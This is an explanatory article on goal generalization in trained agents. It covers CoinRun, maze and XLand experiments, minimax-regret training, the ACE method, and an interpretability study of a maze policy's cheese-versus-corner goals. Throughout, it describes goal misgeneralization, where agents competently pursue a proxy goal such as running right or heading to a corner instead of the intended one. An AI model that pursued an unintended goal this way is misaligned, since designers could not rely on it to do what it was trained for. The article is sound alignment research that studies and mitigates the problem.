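# Documented cases where trained agents generalized the intended goal correctly

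## What it means for a trained agent to generalize its intended goal

Goal generalization concerns what a trained machine-learning system works toward in situations that its training did not include. Engineers train such a system by letting it act or showing it examples, scoring the results, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, both in training and beyond it. Some trained systems continue to pursue that goal in new situations, while others remain skillful but pursue something else, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*.

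The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a coin-collecting agent to explain the idea. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else gives a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still ran and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward was correctly specified, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded only that.

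### Why training leaves the goal open

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings to favor the actions that brought more reward. The algorithm can only use data from situations the agent has visited. In the CoinRun training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right end" led to the same place, so an agent following either rule would have collected the same reward. "Go right" is a *proxy goal* here, meaning a goal that differs from the intended one and earns nearly the same reward in training but calls for different behavior elsewhere.

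Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the problem for learning systems of any kind. Training searches a large family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. If two of them, $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$, both score well there but differ on the test data, which one training finds depends on the system's inductive bias (the tendency of its architecture and training algorithm to favor some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random values training starts from. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to have the advantage when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal, or when it gives the agent something to aim at more often.

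In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two objectives have exactly the same set of best policies in every training situation. (A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from its observations.) They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, and the other objective diverges far enough from the intended one elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often, and Shah and colleagues expect inductive biases to make one of the candidate goals much more likely than the other in practice.

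The ambiguity can also be partial. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the two goals, and that the total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ on average, because it loses nothing in the other levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score can therefore accept this agent whenever $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$.

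Language models reach their final behavior by a similar kind of selection. A developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and *instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, with good responses. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, called *midtraining*. At each stage, the model's outputs are scored only on the material in the training set. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" score equally well in training, but they give different answers on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find.

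Designers can also give the system its goal directly. A *goal-conditioned agent* receives its current goal as an input, as a formula or in words, and may receive a different one the next time. The agent then has less to infer about its goal from training, but it may still respond incorrectly to a goal it has never been given before.

### What can happen when the situation changes

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations seen in training and those seen in testing or use. It can happen without a formal test phase. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to the work by Shah and colleagues, points out that when a system never stops learning, each new moment is a test and everything before it is training.

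Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed looking at such shifts along two axes. People had usually treated robustness as a single quantity, more or less of it. Mikulik separated the question of whether a system's capabilities survive the shift from the question of whether its objective does. For the CoinRun agent with the coin moved to the middle of the level, this gives three results that an observer can tell apart:

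- *Capability failure*: the agent fails because it cannot do the task, whatever its goal. It runs into an enemy or gets stuck at an obstacle.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: the agent stays competent but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. It clears the obstacles, passes the coin and stops at the right-hand end.
- *Correct goal generalization*: the agent stays competent and acts as the intended goal requires. It goes to the coin, wherever the coin is.

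A fourth combination, in which the agent keeps the right goal but loses its skills, is possible in theory, but an observer can infer very little about the goal of an agent stuck behind a crate. The distinction between the two failures matters in practice because, as Langosco and colleagues note, an incompetent agent risks accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Mikulik concludes that for some systems, total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

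"Goal" here describes behavior. Under the definition Shah and colleagues use, a system has a goal in a given setting if it performs some task well there. The definition leaves open whether the system represents that task internally or has anything like a desire.

### The definition in symbols

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used to train the agent, $R$, the intended objective. They call the reward that the agent appears to optimize after the shift, $R'$, the behavioral objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent achieves low reward under $R$ in the new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize some $R' \neq R$. In CoinRun, $R$ is a reward for touching the coin and $R'$ is a reward for moving right.

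The phrase "act capably" needs a test of its own, and theirs compares two explanations of what the agent did. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run. The first explanation treats the system as an agent with some goal, and averages over the possible goals:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of each goal, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing that goal would produce the trajectory. The rival explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, treats the system as a device that follows a fixed rule without pursuing a goal, and averages over possible rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward under $R$ is low and, on average over its trajectories, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

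A correct case can be defined by the same inequality, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, but with high test reward under $R$ instead of low. In a capability failure, the reward is low and the inequality does not hold. Langosco and colleagues tested the measure in a 20 by 20 grid, using routes they had scripted to imitate each kind of policy. Routes to a wrong, fixed square and routes to the true goal were both assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. Routes that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized path got 0.067. The measure therefore separates purposeful from aimless behavior, but the reward is needed to tell whether the agent is pursuing the right goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers there have to judge competence by observing what the system can still do.

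Shah and colleagues add that a system can be said to have a wrong goal only if it is able to carry out the intended one in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would get it to do so. An agent's failure to reach a coin on a ledge too high for it would count as a capability failure. A system that generalizes correctly meets this condition automatically, because it has just carried out the intended goal. The harder problem is that pursuing a proxy could also have earned high reward under $R$ if the test did not separate the proxy from the intended goal.

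### What a report has to contain

Shah and colleagues required their examples of failure to show bad behavior in a setting the system was not trained on, capabilities that visibly survive in that setting, and a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. A documented correct case must meet a comparable set of four requirements.

The *intended goal must be known*, preferably before the test. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek yellow things or lines, which can't be determined from the training data alone. Real systems raise the same difficulty. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on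 shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be harmless. Shah and colleagues could not determine whether this was goal misgeneralization, because the raters had been told to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such replies.

The test must also differ from training in a way that could reveal a wrong goal. If the CoinRun test had used new levels but kept the coin at the right end, the agent would have appeared to pursue the intended goal.

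The agent must *remain competent* after the shift, or the result is not evidence about its goal. The report must also give a *measured result* that can be compared with chance. An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin in its path, so both CoinRun teams worked out how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment over 1,000 episodes, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. The agents in the original experiment missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, which hints that the coin attracted them somewhat. To count as a correct case, an agent must beat the baseline by a much larger margin.

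### Distinguishing tests and held-out tests

Reports that meet these requirements still differ in what their tests could have detected. In a *distinguishing test*, the intended goal and a named proxy goal require different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this formally, with $R$ as the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ as the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ is also optimal for $R$. It is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if some policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable reward under $R$. Moving the coin usually produces a distinguishing level, but not if the new spot is on the only route to the right-hand end, because an agent trying only to reach that end would still collect the coin on the way.

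A *held-out test* uses tasks, languages or environments that the trainers kept out of training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which an agent trains on one set of tasks and is tested on another, with no period of adaptation in between. Good distinguishing tests are also held out, but in a *plain* held-out test, nobody has named a proxy that would have failed. Such a test may include many situations where the intended goal and some proxy call for different behavior, or none, and we can't tell which from the score. Success on it is therefore weaker evidence about the agent's goal than success on a distinguishing test.

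A test that separates the intended goal from one proxy provides evidence only about that proxy. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing coins, but it did not show whether the agent had learned to move right or to move to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs where it reached the wall, the agent kept going.

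### Why correct cases go by other names

Few papers describe their results as correct goal generalization. Langosco and colleagues use the phrase, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues write of "correct generalization", but both do so in work about failures to generalize the intended goal. Most successes are reported as "generalization" or "transfer". The survey by Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines its subject as zero-shot policy transfer, where the aim is to get the highest possible return in test situations after training in other ones. In a typical setup, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. The result is a return, or the gap between training and test returns. A low return may reflect a lack of skill or a wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues observe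 that earlier work had largely failed to separate the two. Researchers had even less reason to ask which goal had produced a high return.

The way researchers look for examples adds to the imbalance. In the discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one reply describes how the team found its demonstrations. In one game, the researchers wanted the agent to become attached to collecting shields, which protected it against monsters. At first it ran away from the monsters instead, so the researchers made them faster than the agent. They also tried many ideas that they left out of the paper. For example, they thought a model used to summarizing news might invent facts when given essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behavior looked more odd than purposeful. Two of the published examples, however, appeared without any effort to induce them.

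Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples designed to show the failure are weak evidence of how likely it is. Estimating that likelihood would require a *base rate*, the share of trained systems in a stated class that end up pursuing the intended goal. Some recent work has begun to drop the focus on failure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates whether knowledge of an agent's training is enough to predict its behavior in unseen environments, and examines agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 new environments each.

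## Game-playing agents trained with the misleading cue partly removed

The games in which researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization also provide some of the best-controlled cases of correct goal generalization. A program builds each level from a random seed, so experimenters can produce many levels and choose whether the intended goal and the proxy lead to the same place in each. They can train several agents, varying only how often the two goals lead to different places or how far apart those places are, and test all the agents on the same kind of level.

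### A few randomly placed coins

Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment with CoinRun. Their original agent had run past the coin after training on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They trained further agents, varying the share of levels that had the coin in a random reachable place. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck on the training levels, which is a capability failure. They also counted how often it missed the coin and reached the end of test levels with randomly placed coins, which is goal misgeneralization.

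Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced it further. Every agent in the series, including the original, trained on 100,000 different levels, so varying the platforms and enemies had not been enough to teach the intended goal. The agents needed variety in where the coin was relative to the end of the level.

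The test levels separate the coin from the right-hand end, so the agent's behavior can show which one it pursues. However, the 2% agent had already met randomly placed coins in training, so this kind of situation was familiar to it. Langosco and colleagues describe this experiment as the one exception to their rule that agents see nothing of the test environment beforehand. The result is good evidence that rare counterexamples can determine which goal an agent learns, but weaker evidence about situations that training left out entirely.

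### What ignoring the coin costs

An estimate of how much reward an agent loses by ignoring the coin helps explain why so few levels can matter. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. They also scripted a policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. This policy ignores the screen, so it gets coins only by accident, but it still got 55.50% of them.

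The trained agent's lead is therefore only 3.63 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues think the lead could plausibly come entirely from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The agent's behavior in individual levels fits this explanation. In one, it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

Suppose, then, that a coin-blind agent gets 55.5% of randomly placed coins and misses the other 44.5%. If a coin is worth 10 and 2% of the training levels have random coins, the agent's average loss per episode is

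$$0.02 \times 0.445 \times 10 = 0.089$$

out of a possible 10, or slightly less than 1%. Even this is probably too high, because it assumes that an agent seeking coins would get every one. The best agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested got 71.70%. Measured against that agent, the standard agent's loss is $0.02 \times (0.7170 - 0.5913) \times 10 \approx 0.025$. The calculation also combines two experiments that did not score their agents in quite the same way. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores are quite different from the original ones, and a member of the original team confirmed to them that it had used another baseline. The result is best read as an order of magnitude.

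A loss this small would be hard to see in a graph of the agent's average reward, but it can still change what the agent learns. The loss is concentrated in a few levels, where a run that takes the coin earns 10 and a run that misses it earns nothing, the largest difference the game allows. CoinRun ends an episode after at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps of training contain at least 200,000 episodes. About 4,000 of those would have a random coin, and an agent that ignores the coin would miss it about 1,780 times. In the other 98% of levels, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same reward, so those levels don't train the agent against going to the coin.

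The agent may still not learn to seek the coin. Training may stop before the small losses have had much effect, or the proxy may be so much easier to learn that these losses make little difference.

### When training can tolerate a proxy

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected value, meaning the average return over a fixed distribution of training levels. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues introduced earlier shows that such training, if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, can accept a proxy-seeking agent when the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$. The full theorem also gives the cost of accepting one. Let $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under the intended goal $R$, on levels drawn from a distribution $\Lambda$, with returns between 0 and 1. Suppose that a larger share $\beta$ of the levels met in use are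 distinguishing by a margin $C$, and that no other level separates the two goals. Training can then accept a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{use}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{use}}) - \beta C$$

The agent scores more than $C$ short of the best possible in every distinguishing level, and these now make up a share $\beta$ of all levels. If $\beta$ is close to 1 and $C$ is large, the agent fails in almost every level, even though its training score was within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

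The theorem assumes the worst case, in which the proxy may earn nothing in distinguishing levels. In CoinRun, the proxy does better than that. With 2% random coins, the coin-blind agent's loss on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.0089, so training that stops within 0.0089 of the best score could accept it. On these figures, training could accept a coin-blind agent whenever $\alpha$ is at most about $2.25\varepsilon$, so raising $\alpha$ just above $\varepsilon$ would not rule it out. The theorem also ignores inductive bias, so it can't be used to predict which acceptable policy training will find.

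Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games on a 13 by 13 grid and trained agents on mixtures of levels in which the share of distinguishing levels was 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100%. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in the most complex game. The ordinary method, called domain randomization, draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. The table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization began to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

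| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

In Keys and Chests, each chest uses up one key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so an agent that collected every key did well. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, where collecting every key wastes time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the agents below these thresholds had learned the game. They scored well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy.

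The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The threshold can depend even on how the game is encoded for the agent. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input was a stack of grids, six of which marked the dish's position and only one the cheese's, and this duplication made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers reduced the six to one, ordinary training became fairly robust to goal misgeneralization even with very few distinguishing levels.

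Longer training also helped. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in the same game, ordinary training gradually stopped producing misgeneralizing agents as it continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, because longer training brings the score closer to the best possible and so reduces $\varepsilon$. The benefit faded at smaller shares of distinguishing levels. Even 1.5 billion steps did not achieve what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million.

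### Looking for the levels where the agent does badly

A designer could raise the share of distinguishing levels directly if the proxy were known in advance, but usually it is not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective for this reason. The *regret* of a policy in a level $\theta$ is the gap between its return and the best return that any policy could get there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

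In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels that gives the current policy the highest average regret, while the training algorithm looks for a policy whose highest regret is as low as possible. A second theorem states that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{use}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{use}}) - \varepsilon$$

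The result doesn't depend on the share $\alpha$. The adversary may choose any distribution of levels, including the one the agent will meet in use, so the agent's regret in use can't exceed its worst-case regret. A policy that sees which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution of levels. If an agent ignored the cheese, the adversary would keep giving it mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the agent stopped ignoring it.

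This guarantee holds only if the adversary can choose any level the agent will meet in use, and if the reward is correct in rare levels as well as common ones. The full guarantee also requires the adversary to find the true worst case, but an imperfect adversary weakens the bound only in proportion to its error. If the agent can't observe everything about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound loosens by that amount.

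The practical methods only approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels for further training. ACCEL also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the starting position, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

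Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with an "oracle" that calculates the true maximum from the map, which they could do only because they know the rules of the game.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. In nearly all experiments, the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training mixture, without being given any information about the proxy.

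Each method still produced agents that misgeneralized when the share of distinguishing levels was low enough, except ACCEL with the oracle, which avoided this at every positive share tested. Prioritized replay can keep only levels it has already drawn, so it helps little when distinguishing levels are very rare. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely earns a high return there by luck. The highest recorded return is then lower than the best possible return, and the adversary passes over levels where the agent is doing badly.

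Success also varied within a single maze. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one fixed layout, some trained agents did poorly at certain positions although they reached the cheese at others.

When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization only if its edits could create some. When the researchers let edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels by itself. DeepMind also adjusted training tasks to the agent's progress in its XLand project, but those agents received their goals as an input.

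It matters that the adversary selects levels for high regret and not just for low scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimized the agent's return. In Cheese in the Corner, with most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Agents trained with it failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Every policy gets a return of zero in an unsolvable maze, so the maze has zero regret and a regret-maximizing adversary does not favor it.

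### Correcting the goal without new rewards

These methods all require the designers to train the agent in distinguishing levels and reward it correctly there. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without those rewards. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, started with an agent trained only on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then went through three more steps.

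1. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mainly moving right, and recorded the images from the first 50 time steps without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, the other to getting the coin.
2. A person looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one of the candidates, and picked the one that showed the intended goal. This choice supplied a single bit of information.
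3. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

On 50,000 further test levels, the ACE agent got the coin in 71.70%, which is 16.20 points above the random right-moving policy. The standard agent's margin was 3.63 points. A "prudent" version, which maximized the average of the two candidate rewards instead of having a human choose between them, got the coin in 65.42%. In the layout where the standard agent jumps against the wall forever, the ACE agent turns back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stays on the left, away from a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters can harm it.

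This is a case of correct goal generalization in a test that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, but the agent had help that an ordinary trained agent would not have. It had seen unlabeled examples of the test situation, a person had chosen between the candidate goals, and it had practiced in the new situation before the final test. The ACE agent still missed 28.30% of the coins, and the study does not show how many of these misses came from lack of skill and how many from still pursuing the proxy. The study covers one game, and because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check how much of the gain would transfer to another game.

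The two candidate rewards also show that the learning system detected the coin. Training with the coin always at the end provided enough information to form the intended goal as a hypothesis, but no basis for choosing it over the other.

### Moving the cue only a short distance

A designer can also weaken a proxy by moving the rewarded object slightly in many levels, rather than anywhere in a few. Shah and colleagues tested this in their own version of CoinRun. They placed the coin at a random horizontal position between some point and the right-hand end of the level, then let it drop onto something solid. For each range of positions, they trained 10 agents, each from a different random starting point, and evaluated them over 1,000 episodes in levels not used for training.

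Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere in it. This is a more demanding test than placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels, because these agents had never seen a coin in the first four-fifths of a level. However, they had seen coins away from the very end much more often, though displaced by smaller distances.

Shah and colleagues found another case of correct generalization in the grid game with apples, monsters and shields. An agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. A shield earns no points but destroys the next monster that hits the agent, so an agent with the intended goal should ignore shields once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step test episodes, and collected fewer apples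 as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which often included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes in the same test. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

Agents trained on the shorter episodes also had the information needed to tell the goals apart, since they ate some apples and were never rewarded for a shield. As with the rare random coins, the question was whether the difference between the goals reduced reward enough to change the agent's behavior.

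The results were less encouraging in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner is an imperfect guide to the cheese in all but the smallest region.

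Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar limit when they used only a small region around the corner for the cheese in the rare levels that distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. Ordinary training did poorly on unrestricted mazes for every region size they tried, though regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

The layout of the games may explain part of the difference. An agent might head for the reward's usual place and take the reward when it comes near. In CoinRun, this agent would do well with coins anywhere, because crossing the level from left to right brings it close to almost any coin. In a maze, the route to one corner passes only a few of the squares. The agent would find nearly all of the cheese during training, when the cheese is in a small corner region, but miss much of it when the cheese could be anywhere. If this is right, the success with coins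 in the rightmost 20% rules out an agent that only runs right, but not one that also goes for coins it passes.

### Inside a network with a mixed goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such a mixture in one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. The agent was a neural network with 3.5 million parameters, trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. To see what it would do when the cheese was elsewhere, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the training region and the maze had a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate.

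The researchers removed the mazes where the cheese was on the way to the corner, and the network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the rest. Because of that removal, this figure is harder to explain as an accident than a similar score in CoinRun. In many of the other runs, the network ignored the cheese and went toward the corner, and in some it reached neither.

The agent's choices were partly predictable. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time. The model used the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and along the path. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there, so cheese just behind a wall could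 attract the agent even if the route to it was long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances. They found mostly consistent patterns in more than a dozen other networks trained with other cheese regions.

They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 squares by 16. The researchers inspected these and found 11 with high values at the cheese's position. To test what these 11 channels do, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. The swap changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels thus affect behavior mainly through the cheese's location, although the 11% suggests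 that they also carry some other information.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single number out of 32,768. When they set one value in one of the cheese channels to +5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and it worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top-right corner, so the corner still attracted the agent despite the artificial cheese signal. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

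A final set of experiments separated the two goals more directly. The researchers recorded the network's internal values in a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's values as the agent chose its moves. This made the agent much less likely to go toward the cheese. They also computed a "top-right" difference by comparing the original maze with one that extended farther toward that corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to go there. Applying both adjustments together produced both effects. However, adding the cheese difference did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner difference did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

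## Agents told their goal and tested on goals they had never been given

The agents in CoinRun and the maze games each had a single goal, which they had to learn from the reward. Researchers can give one trained goal-conditioned agent thousands of different goals and check whether its behavior changes to match. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents of this kind, which DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D environment called XLand.

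### How an XLand task works

An XLand task combines a world, a game and one or two other players. A program generates the world by laying out tiles at different heights, connecting them with ramps, and adding movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for 5 seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for 3 seconds, after which it reappears where it started. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time.

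Each player in an XLand game has a goal made of predicates, which are simple statements that are true or false at any given moment. A predicate uses one of four relations: near, on, see or hold. For example, "near(me, yellow sphere)" is true when the player is within 1 meter of the yellow sphere. XLand has 212 predicates, and a goal can require that one be false. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can offer several options joined by "or".

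In one example, the player should either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding the yellow one. As a formula, this is

$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

where $\phi_1$ is "I hold the purple sphere", $\phi_2$ is "I am near the yellow sphere", $\phi_3$ is "I see the opponent" and $\phi_4$ is "the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere". Each predicate has the value 1 if it is true in the current state $s$ and 0 if it is false. The reward at that step is

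$$r_g(s) = \max\big\{\min[\phi_1(s),\phi_2(s)],\ \min[\phi_2(s),\phi_3(s),\phi_4(s)]\big\}$$

Each minimum is 1 only if every predicate in that option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. A player holding the purple sphere on the far side of the world earns 0. If the player carries the purple sphere to within a meter of the yellow one, it earns 1 for every step it stays there. If the player then drops the purple sphere and moves away from it, the player keeps earning 1 per step only while it can see the opponent and the opponent leaves the yellow sphere alone.

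At every step, the agent receives its own goal as an encoded formula, along with an image of what its avatar sees and readings about any object it is holding. It doesn't receive the other players' goals, and it never observes the reward, which only the training algorithm uses.

### Training on tasks that suit the agent

Many randomly generated tasks would be too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. The training system therefore tested each proposed task with ten episodes played by the current agent and ten by a player acting at random. It accepted the task if the agent seldom scored high but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. Unlike regret-based training, this filter needed no estimate of the best possible return. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents in parallel and adjusted the acceptance thresholds during training by copying the more successful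 agents' settings with small changes.

DeepMind trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the one before. Agents in the first two generations earned reward for satisfying their goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore and to change things in the world. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward. According to DeepMind's summary of the project, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks.

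### Results on games kept out of training

The test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game. The agent played each with seven different sets of co-players, for 11,746 tasks in total. During training, the task generator rejected any world that matched a test world and any game that matched a test game, including games that differed from a test game only in the colors of the objects.

This rule applied to whole games, that is, to the combination of all the players' goals. A goal in the test set could still have come up in training with a different goal for the opponent. Stooke and colleagues mention this possibility for hide and seek. The agents had never played it, but they had played games where they had to see another player who had a different goal. They had therefore probably seen the simplest test goals in training, but almost certainly not the more complex ones, since there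 are more than $10^{18}$ possible goals with three options of three predicates each.

Stooke and colleagues measured agents in two ways. *Participation* is the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward, even for a single step. The *normalized score* is the agent's return divided by an estimate of the best achievable return, which comes from the researchers' best mixture of trained agents. The score can exceed 100% because an agent can beat that mixture.

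| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalized score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalized score, median | 79% | 112% |

Participation is weak evidence of which goal an agent is pursuing. The second-generation agent participated in 91% of the tasks even though it had been rewarded for undoing its goals as well as for satisfying them. The 10th-percentile score is more informative because it means the final agent achieved at least 82% of the estimated best return in about nine-tenths of the test games.

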